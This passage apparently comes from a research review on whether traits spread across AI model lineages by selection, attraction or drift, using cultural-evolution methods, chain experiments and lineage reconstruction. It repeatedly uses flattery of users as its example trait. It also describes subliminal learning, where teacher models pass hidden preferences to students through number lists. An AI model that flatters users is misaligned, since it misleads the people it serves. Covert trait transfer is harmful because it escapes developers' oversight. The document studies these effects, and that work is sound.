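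Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no bias could produce this pattern. Suppose the model always repeats the proportion it has just seen. After seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 in a hundred, and the next ten flips, drawn at that rate, might by chance include six heads or eight. Eventually all ten flips come up the same, and after that the chain can't change. This is drift, and unlike attraction, its outcome depends on the starting proportion, since a chain that begins with 70% heads has a 70% chance of ending with all heads.

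Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number of heads. For GPT-4o-mini, the outcome depended on the start, just as repetition would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and it wasn't concentrated at the two extremes. The two Claude models centred on a fair coin. When the question was about lifespans, every model's answers converged, including GPT-4o-mini's, so a bias in one task doesn't guarantee a bias in another.

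GPT-4o's chains ended near all heads from every starting point. According to Cui and Yu, the model avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only state where a chain could get stuck. So the test correctly detected a bias, but the bias was much smaller than the outcome suggested.

In these experiments, the same unchanged model answers at every step. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* comes closer to the spread of a trait across models, because it trains a new model in each generation on text from the previous one. It started some series of models with ordinary text and others with artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular. One of the traits it measured was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Over ten generations, this fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in the artificial series, while the ordinary series ended at 0.31.

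The two series may have been approaching an attractor, but both had been falling since the third generation and might have fallen further. The researchers also fine-tuned the same base model each time, so every generation had the same built-in biases. In practice, developers change their base models, which could move or remove the attractor.

### The telephone game

Acerbi and Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that chains of language models favour some of the same content as chains of people, including gender stereotypes, threats and negative information. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, first posted in July 2024, Perez, Kovač and colleagues looked for attractors by starting chains from widely different texts.

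They used six models, three tasks and 20 texts written by people. The model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination, 1,800 in all, with 50 steps in each chain. At every step they scored the text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. For each model, task and trait, they then fitted a straight line:

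final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 0, all texts end up with the same value wherever they started. If s is 1 and I is 0, texts on average keep the value they had. The attractor is the value x at which the line predicts no change, so x = I + sx and therefore x = I/(1 − s). Its strength is 1 − s, the fraction of the distance to the attractor that a text covers in 50 steps.

For example, suppose the line for toxicity has I = 0.06 and s = 0.4. The attractor is at 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, and its strength is 0.6. After 50 steps, a text that starts at 0.8 scores 0.38, and one that starts at 0 scores 0.06. After another 50 steps, the first text would score about 0.21. Neither text reaches 0.1, so the position of the attractor is an extrapolation. To check their method, the researchers estimated attractors from the first ten steps alone and found that the estimates agreed reasonably well with the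 results after 50.

Every combination of model, task and trait tested had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, presumably because an open-ended task gives a model more room to follow its own tendencies. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most texts it quickly fell close to zero. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic by the ninth, so a test of single answers would have wrongly predicted which model's texts would be less toxic after a long chain.

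For two of the models, the researchers also compared the base version with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning appeared to strengthen the attraction for toxicity and weaken it for difficulty. It also moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attraction when people have strong, uniform preferences about a trait. If so, and if most raters enjoy flattery, fine-tuning could strengthen the attraction towards it.

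An observer could fit the same line to lineages of AI models, using a base model's rate of flattery as the initial value and a distant descendant's as the final value. But measurement error can create a false attractor. If half the variance in the base models' scores came from the particular questions in the test, the line would have a slope of about 0.5 even if no lineage had changed. Models that scored high by luck would have descendants with more ordinary scores, as if something had pulled them towards the average. The observer could score each base model on two separate sets of questions and correct the slope using the disagreement between the two scores.

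### Chains on newer models

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) used longer chains, mostly with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model repeatedly altered a small program for moving an agent around a grid, and the researchers accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Prompt wording and the choice of model affected how quickly this happened, but the pattern held across the prompts and models tested.

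In other chains, a conventional program replaced a random part of the code with new random code. These chains did not converge in a comparable way, so the convergence came from the language model and not from a shortage of possible programs. However, when a chain keeps revisiting its own structures, that is evidence only that it settles somewhere. Chains with different starting programs might settle in different places.

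A chain can keep changing after it has settled. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that when a model repeatedly revises its own drafts, they move into a region the model tends toward and then keep changing in small ways. This matches Sperber's account of how traditions behave near an attractor.

Recycling text doesn't by itself create an attractor. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses programs much simpler than LLMs, which predict each word from the few before it and then learn from their own output. With unlimited text and no filtering, there is a continuous range of stable outcomes, and the one reached depends on the starting text.

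With limited text, rare words disappear by chance. A word that makes up one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 10,000 words, and if the new text fully replaces the old, the word can't come back. This loss is drift, because the word's expected frequency doesn't change from one generation to the next. Under drift, as under selection, the outcome depends on how common the trait was at the start. If many separate populations each started with a trait at 20%, drift alone would eventually spread it to every model in about a fifth of the populations and eliminate it from the rest.

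### Where the test misleads

A trait that starts at zero can still spread almost entirely by selection rather than attraction. Suppose that one copy in a thousand acquires a habit by accident, and that models with the habit again leave 10% more descendants. The habit then goes from zero to 99% in about 96 generations, the same time selection took without accidents when the habit started at 1%. Accidents alone would take about 4,600 generations.

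Biologists call such repeated accidents recurrent mutation. They differ from the attraction in the earlier example only in rate, occurring in one copy in a thousand instead of one in ten. Researchers could estimate the rate by repeatedly fine-tuning models that lack the habit and counting how many acquire it.

The outcome of attraction can also depend on the starting population, most obviously when there are several attractors. In Henrich and Boyd's moon model, a population that starts entirely on one side of the boundary between attractors ends at the attractor on that side, even without selection. AI systems can behave like this too. Gurkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which 700 loops from text to image and back ended on 12 visual motifs. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that once a loop falls into a repetitive template,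 its later outputs may remain stuck in it.

A straight-line fit can hide dependence on the starting point. Suppose texts start with positivity scores spread evenly from −1 to 1, and every text that starts negative ends at −0.5 while every text that starts positive ends at 0.5. The fitted line has intercept I = 0 and slope s = 0.75, which implies a single weak attractor at zero, even though no text ends near zero. Perez and colleagues found two peaks in the positivity of texts from both Llama 3 models, so the single attractor they estimated may be misleading for those models. Plotting the final values against the initial ones would reveal the problem.

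Attraction may also become stronger as a trait becomes more common, if models learn from each other's outputs. Suppose each new model starts with the weights of one randomly chosen model and trains on answers from a second. If the second model has the habit, a new model that would otherwise lack it acquires it with probability 0.1, and no model ever loses it. Having the habit doesn't make a model more likely to leave descendants, so this is attraction, much like biased gene conversion. But the habit can't appear if no model already has it, and it takes about 92 generations to go from 1% to 99%, almost as long as under selection.

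The effect of RLHF can also depend on how often the base model already flatters, since RLHF has little to amplify in a model that almost never does. Flattery might then appear only in the descendants of base models that already flattered a little, even though the change from one model to the next counts as attraction. Researchers could test this by giving the same RLHF training to base models that flatter at different rates.

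Selection may be acting even when a trait returns to the same share from every starting point, as with the earlier example of a habit that settles at m/s. The chain experiments can't show how often this happens because, as Mesoudi notes, most of them are designed in a way that can detect only transformation. Outside the experiments, selection might produce the same trait faster or hold it back. To find out, researchers would have to let several versions compete to be passed on.

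## What the speed and curve of spread can show

Selection spreads a trait slowly while it is rare, whereas attraction is fastest at the start. So an observer who missed the start might still be able to identify the process from the curve of the trait's share over time.

### Two curves from one simulation

Mesoudi compares the curves in a simple simulation. Each individual has a trait value between 0 and 100, and the starting values average 10, with a standard deviation of 1. In every round, new individuals replace all the old ones. Each newcomer copies the highest value from the previous round with probability s, and otherwise copies someone at random. The newcomer then makes two random changes to the copied value. One is a copying error, which is equally likely to raise or lower the value. The other can only raise it, by β points on average. If β is zero, only selection can move the average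 in a consistent direction, and if s is zero, only transformation can.

As long as values are well below 100, these rules imply that the average, z̄, changes in each round by about:

Δz̄ = s(z_max − z̄) + β

Here z_max is the highest value in the population. The second term is constant, so if β is 1 and s is 0, the average rises by one point each round until values reach the limit. Mesoudi calls this curve r-shaped.

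The selection term depends on the gap between the highest value and the average, which changes as the simulation runs. Suppose there are 1,000 individuals, s is 0.1 and copying errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest starting value will be about 13, so the average rises by only 0.3 in the first round. About 100 newcomers copy that value, and copying error puts the highest of them about 2.5 points above it. The highest value thus rises faster than the average, and the gap widens towards 25 points, where the average also gains 2.5 points a round. Once the highest value reaches 100, the gap closes and the average rises more slowly, which gives an S-shaped curve.

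Selection between two variants produces an S-shaped curve. *Biased transmission* describes a simulation in which individuals who meet someone with the favoured variant adopt it one time in ten. The variant spreads slowly at first because few people meet anyone who has it, and slows again when few are left to convert. If p is its share of the population, the gain in each round is 0.1p(1 − p). Under attraction, where each copy that lacks the variant acquires it with probability 0.1 per round, the gain is 0.1(1 − p), which is largest at the start. An observer could therefore plot both ln[p/(1 − p)] and ln(1 − p) against time. The first plot is a straight line under constant selection, and the second is a straight line under constant attraction.

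Henrich (2001) relied on this contrast in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*. Studies of how innovations spread usually find S-shaped curves, and from this Henrich concluded that biased cultural transmission, a form of selection, is the main force in behavioural change.

### S-shaped curves without selection

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence of selection, because transformation can produce one too. Mesoudi notes that this can happen when individuals differ in how strongly they transform what they copy. Suppose 100 lineages start with a trait value of 10, and an observer counts those that have reached 50. Ten lineages gain 8 points per generation, 20 gain 6, 40 gain 5, 20 gain 4 and 10 gain 2.5. The count is 10 after five generations, 30 after seven, 70 after eight, 90 after ten and 100 after sixteen. These counts form an S-shaped curve, although each lineage's trait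 value rises in a straight line and no lineage leaves more descendants than another.

Variation doesn't always have this effect. If each model has a constant chance of acquiring a habit, but that chance differs between models, the most susceptible ones acquire it first and the curve is still steepest at the start.

Biologists who study animal behaviour met the same problem when they used S-shaped curves as a sign that animals were learning from each other. *The effect of task structure on diffusion dynamics* (Hoppitt, Kandler and colleagues, 2010) showed that animals learning alone can also produce an S if the task has several steps. In AI, a habit might appear only after a change in the training data and then a change in the reward. If each change has a probability of 0.1 per generation, no model acquires the habit in the first generation and 1% do in the second. The share of models acquiring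 it peaks at 3.9 percentage points around the tenth generation and then falls, which produces an S. The test can also miss social learning, which sometimes gives an r-shaped curve, as Hoppitt (2010) notes in another paper.

Momentum can also produce an S-shaped curve, as in a simulation described in *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018), where words become more popular simply because they have been gaining popularity. For AI, the most troublesome case may be models that learn from each other's outputs. In the earlier example where each new model trains on another model's answers, the habit's share grows by 0.1p(1 − p) per generation, the same formula as for selection.

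An observer who starts measuring late can also mistake selection for attraction. If half the models already have the trait, only the upper half of the S-curve remains, so the spread slows from the first measurement.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* contains the only published set of S-shaped curves for AI models, which plot the growth of the ten largest families on Hugging Face by each model's creation date. But the curves count models rather than the share of models with a given trait. A family could grow from ten models to 5,000 while the share that flattered users stayed at 30%. The running total of any burst of activity that builds up and dies away is also S-shaped, so the flat top may only mean that developers had moved on to a newer base model.

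To study a trait, an observer would need its share among the models uploaded each month. The dataset contains creation dates, licences and languages, so the observer could probably calculate this share for licences and languages. The paper treats its data as a snapshot and leaves trends over time to later work.

### The effect of population size

Mesoudi also varied the number of individuals. Selection reached the top of the scale sooner in larger populations, while transformation took the same time in all of them. When both operated, population size had a weaker effect. Selection needs variation to act on, and when more individuals make copying errors, the best error is likely to be better. Each individual's tendency to transform a trait doesn't depend on how many others there are.

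Selection strengthens slowly as the population grows. If trait values follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, so a hundredfold increase in population only about doubles the strength of selection. In Henrich and Boyd's model of skill, improvement similarly depends on the logarithm of group size.

Mesoudi suggests using this difference as a test. Some studies have found more complex technology in larger populations, which would point to selection. A study of folk tales, however, found no effect of population size, which would point to transformation. Archaeologists and anthropologists still dispute the findings on technology, partly because past population sizes are hard to estimate.

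If a trait spreads no faster in a larger population, that is not good evidence against selection. A habit with a 10% advantage takes about 96 generations to go from 1% to 99% of models, whether there are 10,000 models or a million. A larger population speeds up selection only where it supplies better variants.

It is also unclear how to count an AI population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* includes all existing models and their variants, which would be nearly two million on Hugging Face alone. But a few developers make most of the base models, and fine-tuned models that inherit their flattery from the same base model aren't independent. If 10,000 models inherited their flattery unchanged from ten base models, the most flattering would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.9 if all 10,000 varied independently.

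The relevant number is therefore how many independently varying versions the person or group choosing can pick from. Inside a company, this may be the number of candidates that engineers test before a release, such as the handful of versions of the GPT-4o update that users tried, but companies rarely publish it.

Large and small populations of models differ in more than size. General chatbots have more versions than specialised tools, but they also have more users, whose ratings may make transformation stronger. An experiment could avoid this problem by running a simulated market like that of Pilgrim and colleagues with 20 agents and with 2,000, under the same rules.

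### Separating a trend from chance

Drift can produce a convincing S-curve too. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues simulated a word that gained and lost popularity by chance. When they averaged its frequency over five long periods, the jagged line became a smooth S. They therefore tested real changes in English against drift with the frequency increment test, a method from genetics.

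Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, devised the test. It takes each change in a variant's frequency and divides it by a measure of how large chance changes tend to be. Chance moves a frequency further when the variant is near 50% than when it is very rare or very common, and further over a long interval than a short one. If ν_i is the frequency at time t_i, the rescaled change is:

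Y_i = (ν_i − ν_{i−1}) / √[2ν_{i−1}(1 − ν_{i−1})(t_i − t_{i−1})]

Under drift, these values should scatter around zero, with a variance of about 1/N, where N is the population size. The test asks whether their average, Ȳ, is further from zero than the scatter would explain. With L changes and a sample variance of S², the statistic is:

t = Ȳ / √(S²/L)

This is an ordinary t-test with L − 1 degrees of freedom. It doesn't require knowing N, because it estimates the strength of drift from the scatter. It needs at least three time points, since a single change has no scatter.

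For example, suppose the share of models with some habit is 20%, 28%, 35%, 42% and 48% in five successive generations. The rescaled changes are 0.141, 0.110, 0.104 and 0.086, which gives t ≈ 9.6 and p ≈ 0.002, so drift is an unlikely explanation. If the shares were instead 20%, 35%, 25%, 50% and 48%, the total rise would be the same, but t would be about 1.0 and p about 0.40, so drift could easily have produced the series.

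Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They rejected drift for six verbs and estimated that about 30% of such rejections would be false. Four of the six had moved towards the irregular form, including "dive", whose past tense shifted from "dived" to "dove". Newberry and colleagues suggest that "dove" spread because cars made "drive" and "drove" more common, and "dove" rhymes with "drove".

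They also studied the spread of "do" in sentences such as "You do not say", which replaced "You say not". They rejected drift for negative statements and commands but not for questions. They propose that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency.

### A trend without selection

Mesoudi objects that these results show only that some forms increased in a consistent direction, which either selection or biased transformation could cause. The series from 20% to 48%, for example, follows the earlier rule for attraction, under which no model leaves more descendants than another. The test correctly rejects drift for this series, but anyone who took that as evidence of selection would be wrong.

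Part of the disagreement is over how to define selection. Newberry and colleagues count any bias in copying as selection, which can include a speaker who hears "dived" and says "dove". Under the narrower definition, that is transformation. Their rhyming explanation fits either process, because speakers might prefer "dove" among the forms they have heard or produce it themselves by analogy with "drove".

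A closer look at the curve would help little over so short a period. If models with the habit left about 39% more descendants than others, selection would give shares of 20%, 26%, 32%, 40% and 48%. These differ from the attraction series by at most three percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about five points for each share in a sample of 100 models per generation.

The test can be unreliable even for detecting a trend. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis of the verbs with different ways of grouping the years. In most groupings, between three and seven verbs appeared to be under selection, which supports the broad conclusion that drift could explain most of the changes. But the verbs varied with the grouping. "Sneak" appeared to be under selection in almost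 every grouping that put similar numbers of examples in each period, and in none that used periods of equal length.

The test can miss strong selection. In one set of simulations by Karjus and colleagues, a variant with a 10% advantage started at 5% and spread over 200 generations. When they grouped the generations into ten periods, the test missed the selection more than 90% of the time. The change was over within a few periods, and the rest of the series was nearly flat. S-shaped curves also tend to violate the test's assumption that the rescaled changes follow a normal distribution.

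In *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) applied a newer method to English verbs and found it more reliable than earlier ones. The method estimates how strong selection is, but a steady bias in transformation could presumably still look like selection.

### Series of AI model releases

No published study appears to have used the frequency increment test or a similar test on a series of AI model releases. The closest work is mainly theoretical. Riis uses the standard genetic model of drift to analyse the loss of rare words. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies population genetics to groups of models that train on each other's outputs. Whoever runs such a group can control selection and decide which models to merge.

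The test would be hard to apply to AI releases. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, points out that the test is unbiased only if the population size stays constant and there is no sampling noise, whereas the number of AI models has grown quickly. Nishino addresses this by estimating the strength of drift from other genes that are not under selection. The AI equivalent would be traits that neither developers' choices nor training push in any direction, and these may be hard to find.

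The available series are also short. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for friend-like behaviour. Grouping these by half-year would give six points of about 17 models each, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points for a share near 50%. Feder and colleagues found that their test loses power with samples of 100 or fewer. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest there may be no recent rise in flattery to test.

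## Whether the trait stays within lines of descent

If models inherit the trait, most models that have it should have parents that had it, and it should last for some generations after conditions stop favouring it. If training instead produces the trait anew in each model, it should appear in models whose parents lacked it, disappear when the training changes, and return if developers go back to the old training.

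To tell inheritance from attraction, an observer needs to know how often children have the trait when their parent has it and how often they have it when their parent lacks it. Suppose 90% of flattering models' children flatter. If only 2% of blunt models' children do, flattery is mostly inherited. If 88% do, training produces flattery almost regardless of the parent. If 40% do, both inheritance and attraction contribute. The observer needs both figures because the share among flattering models' children is 90% in all three cases.

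Persistence within a lineage is evidence of inheritance, which selection requires, but not of selection itself. A trait can pass down every line even if its carriers leave no more descendants than other models do.

### Licences on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the largest study of traits in AI family trees, covers 1.86 million models. The researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its listed licence, languages and task, as its DNA, and measured how similar two models were by the terms they shared. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, so traits follow the tree to some extent.

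Sibling models, which are fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect, because two sets of errors separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Cousins and other models of the same generation were also unusually alike. The researchers concluded that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. They found the same general pattern with six measures of similarity, three based on metadata and three on model cards, the pages that document each model.

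Licences provide the clearest example. Parent and child models had different licences in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances. For each pair of common licences, the researchers checked which way most changes went, then looked for a single ordering that fitted these directions. The best ordering matched 132 of 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. Seven of its first eight licences are commercial or otherwise restrictive, and none of its last eight is commercial.

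Some of these changes may break the parent model's licence terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, but models under it most often change to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has that condition.

These consistent differences between parents and children are evidence of attraction, but the ordering doesn't show that licences evolve step by step. If uploaders ignored the parent's licence and chose one by habit, most changes would still go towards licences with a higher ratio of share among children to share among parents. Ranking licences by that ratio would then produce a perfect ordering.

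### When siblings are more alike than parent and child

A simple calculation shows how directed change can make siblings so similar. Suppose 70% of traits never change, and each of the other 30% switches in a fixed direction with probability 0.8. A child matches its parent on a changeable trait only if the trait doesn't switch, so the share of traits on which they match is:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76

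Siblings match on a changeable trait if both switch or neither does, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their share of matching traits is therefore:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.904

When changes are rare and independent, the order reverses, and a model resembles its parent more than its siblings. If each trait has a 5% chance of changing from parent to child, and siblings hardly ever change to the same new value, parent and child match on 95% of traits and siblings on about 90%.

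The changes must be common as well as directed. For a single trait, let p₀ be the probability that a child keeps the parent's value, and let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities that it takes each other value. Parent and child match with probability p₀, and siblings match with probability p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + … . That sum can't exceed the largest of these probabilities, so siblings can match more often than parent and child only if some new value is more common among the children than the parent's value.

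On average, licences change too rarely to meet this condition. If every family changed licence at the average rate of 15%, parent and child would match 85% of the time and siblings only 72% to 75%. Licences could contribute to the sibling result only if the changes were concentrated in families where most children switched.

Much of the resemblance may come from how people and software describe models. Siblings share a tag that names their parent, which the parent itself lacks, so including that tag in the comparison would make siblings look more alike. Automatic templates have a similar effect. Children's model cards are about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivative models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". These are real, directed changes in how people document models, but they are weak evidence about behaviour such as flattery.

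Large families also dominate the sibling comparison, because the researchers sampled siblings in proportion to the number of pairs in each family. A parent with 500 children contributes 500 parent–child pairs but 124,750 sibling pairs. The data contain 191,072 parent–child pairs and almost 120 million sibling pairs. The researchers compared siblings with their own parent, so the contrast is fair, but it mainly describes the biggest families. Averaging within each family first would give small families equal weight.

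Researchers could apply the sibling test to behaviour by measuring flattery in a parent model and its children. Suppose fine-tuning raises flattery by d percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of σ between children. The average squared gap is then d² + σ² between parent and child and 2σ² between siblings. Siblings are therefore closer when d is greater than σ. With d = 10 and σ = 4, the typical gaps are 10.8 points between parent and child and 5.7 between siblings. With d = 2, the gaps are 4.5 and 5.7, so the test would miss the attraction, even though flattery would rise by 20 points over ten generations.

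### Swapping base models and training data

Models in one family often come from one developer, who may train them all on similar data. They may therefore resemble each other because of shared training rather than inheritance, much as human relatives may resemble each other because they eat the same food. Adoption studies help separate these two causes in people, and researchers can do something similar with models by swapping their training data.

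Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, made such a swap to trace the source of 32 cognitive biases. One example is framing, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have had similar biases.

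The models grouped mainly by base model. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The groups overlapped a good deal, but only grouping by base model was statistically significant on this measure. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned.

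The base models barely showed some of these biases. One test measured whether a model judges valid arguments by how believable their conclusions are. OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models still moved in the direction typical of their base. The children apparently inherited a tendency to respond to fine-tuning in a particular way. This is attraction, because fine-tuning changes each child in a consistent direction, but the direction depends on ancestry. Comparing only the parents' scores with the children's would have missed this inheritance.

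Each comparison has only two base models, so the experiment can't show which feature of the base model matters. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in their original training data.

### Reconstructing a family tree

Because the parent tags on Hugging Face are incomplete, several methods try to recover the tree from the models themselves.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics. They gave each model 128 openings of texts and had it continue each one 32 times. An opening plays the part of a gene, and the possible next tokens are its variants. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that two models give to the same token after the same opening, the models' similarity is:

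S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

The sums run over all openings and tokens. S is 1 if the models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never produce the same token. The distance between two models is −ln S, and a standard algorithm builds a tree from these distances.

The method correctly reconstructed the relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B and grouped most of 156 models with their known families. But it mixed together three separately built families, OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which had trained on similar web text. Similar outputs can therefore come from similar training data as well as from descent. The method also puts every model at the tip of a branch, as biologists do with living species. That is wrong for a model such as Mistral 7B, which is still available alongside its descendants.

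In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models by the meaning of their whole answers to 600 prompts. Their method distinguished documented relatives from random pairs with about 93% accuracy, against 74% for PhyloLM. But the distances between models are a poor measure of how much training separates them. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on ten mathematics examples moved it 0.69 units from its starting point, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80.

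Neither method can tell from similarity alone which of two models is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a model gives higher probability to examples it has trained on, and that its children partly keep this increase. A child should therefore clearly beat its parent on the one task it was fine-tuned for and do about as well on the rest. The paper scores a possible parent by taking the child's largest gain over it and subtracting the larger of the second-largest gain and the largest loss. If the child's gains on three tasks are 0.5, 0 and 0, the score is 0.5. Its gains over a grandparent might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0, which gives a score of 0.1.

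One method for identifying a model's parent was tested on 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. It picked the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with new examples of the same kind. Guessing would be right about one time in six for the smaller trees and one in eight for the larger ones. Comparing the models' weights recovered every link between parent and child, but not which of the two was the parent, and outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models.

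Weights can also help check whether a claimed parent is the real one. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, build a third model from the difference between the claimed parent's weights and the child's. If the claim is true, the knowledge the child has kept and the knowledge in this third model should together account for the parent's knowledge.

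A tree based on behaviour is risky here because training can give unrelated models the same habits. The tree may then place those models together, and the habits will seem to follow lines of descent. It is safer to build the tree from records or weights and measure the trait separately.

### Phylogenetic signal

In biology, phylogenetic signal is the tendency of related species to resemble each other more than they would by chance. Linguists have borrowed the idea, as in *Phylogenetic signal in phonotactics* (2020), a study of how languages combine sounds.

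The usual measures start from Brownian motion, in which a trait takes random steps with no preferred direction. Two lineages then resemble each other only because of the steps they shared before they split. If two models are each four generations from the root of the tree and share the first three generations, the expected correlation between their trait values is 3/4.

One measure, Blomberg's K, is 1 if the data fit this pattern and 0 if the trait is scattered at random over the tree. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) calculated K for a family of languages on 1,000 likely trees, because linguists are unsure which tree is correct. The same precaution would make sense for AI models whose ancestry is uncertain.

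Another measure, Pagel's λ, is the number between 0 and 1 that makes the expected correlations best fit the data when they are all multiplied by it. If models with an expected correlation of 3/4 actually have one of 3/8, λ is 0.5. According to *Is your phylogeny informative?* (2011), biologists take a λ near 1 as strong signal, and a λ near 0 as a sign that natural selection or some other process has erased that signal. For AI models, attraction could easily be that other process.

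### One equation for selection and attraction

Biologists often describe a trait that doesn't wander freely with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model. In each generation, the trait moves part of the way towards a fixed value, θ, with some random error, ε:

new value = x + α(θ − x) + ε

Here x is the old value and α is the fraction of the gap that closes. If α is 0, the equation describes Brownian motion. Biologists usually interpret θ as the best value for survival and reproduction, and α as the strength of selection towards it. But the equation also describes attraction. In the earlier example of guided variation, training closed a quarter of the gap between a model's wordiness and 0.80, which fits the equation with α = 0.25, θ = 0.80 and no error.

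Selection can produce the same movement. Suppose copying is unbiased, wordiness follows a normal distribution with variance V, and a model's expected number of descendants is proportional to exp[−(x − θ)²/2ω²], so models further from θ leave fewer. A larger ω means weaker selection. The change in average wordiness is then:

Δz̄ = [V/(V + ω²)](θ − z̄)

If V is 0.01 and ω² is 0.03, the fraction in square brackets is 0.25. As long as copying errors restore the variance in each generation, average wordiness rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and then to 0.575, as it did under guided variation. Fitting the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model to the averages would therefore give the same α and θ in both cases. In the Price equation, though, the whole change appears in the transformation term under guided variation and in the selection term here.

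A pull towards θ also erases phylogenetic signal, whichever process causes the pull. Once the trait has settled around θ, the correlation between two lineages is multiplied by (1 − α)² in each generation after they split. With α = 0.25, the correlation is 0.56 after one generation and 0.18 after three.

The biological interpretation makes sense when each branch of the tree represents a whole species, because selection can act among the members of that species. On a tree of individual AI models, selection affects how many children a model has, and a pull on the trait as it passes from parent to child is attraction. This distinction holds only if the tree includes every child. If some are missing, as with the unreleased versions of the GPT-4o update, selection can look like attraction.

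### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also inherit traits through training data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers give a teacher model a preference for owls and prompt it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains words and train a student model on the rest. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before this training.

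*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trait passed on in Cloud's experiments only if teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation: under certain conditions, when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs also moves its weights towards the other's. A trait that spreads this way should stay largely within the descendants of one base model, even if other models train on the same data.

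Later work supports a weaker version of this rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any student in a comparison group did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

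The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by contrast, found that number data did not transfer a preference for any of three animals from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. How closely such a trait follows lines of descent therefore depends partly on the training method.

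The effect can also weaken or disappear when the training method or system prompt changes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, but not with full training, which updates all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training in a Pythia model, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% under an empty one, compared with 9% before training.

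Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations. For each, they trained a fresh copy of the same base model only on numbers produced by the previous generation. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation, while the untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, the preference lost about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation. Every model had exactly one successor, so the preference persisted without any selection. The rate of loss may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three lineages for producing plenty of usable data.

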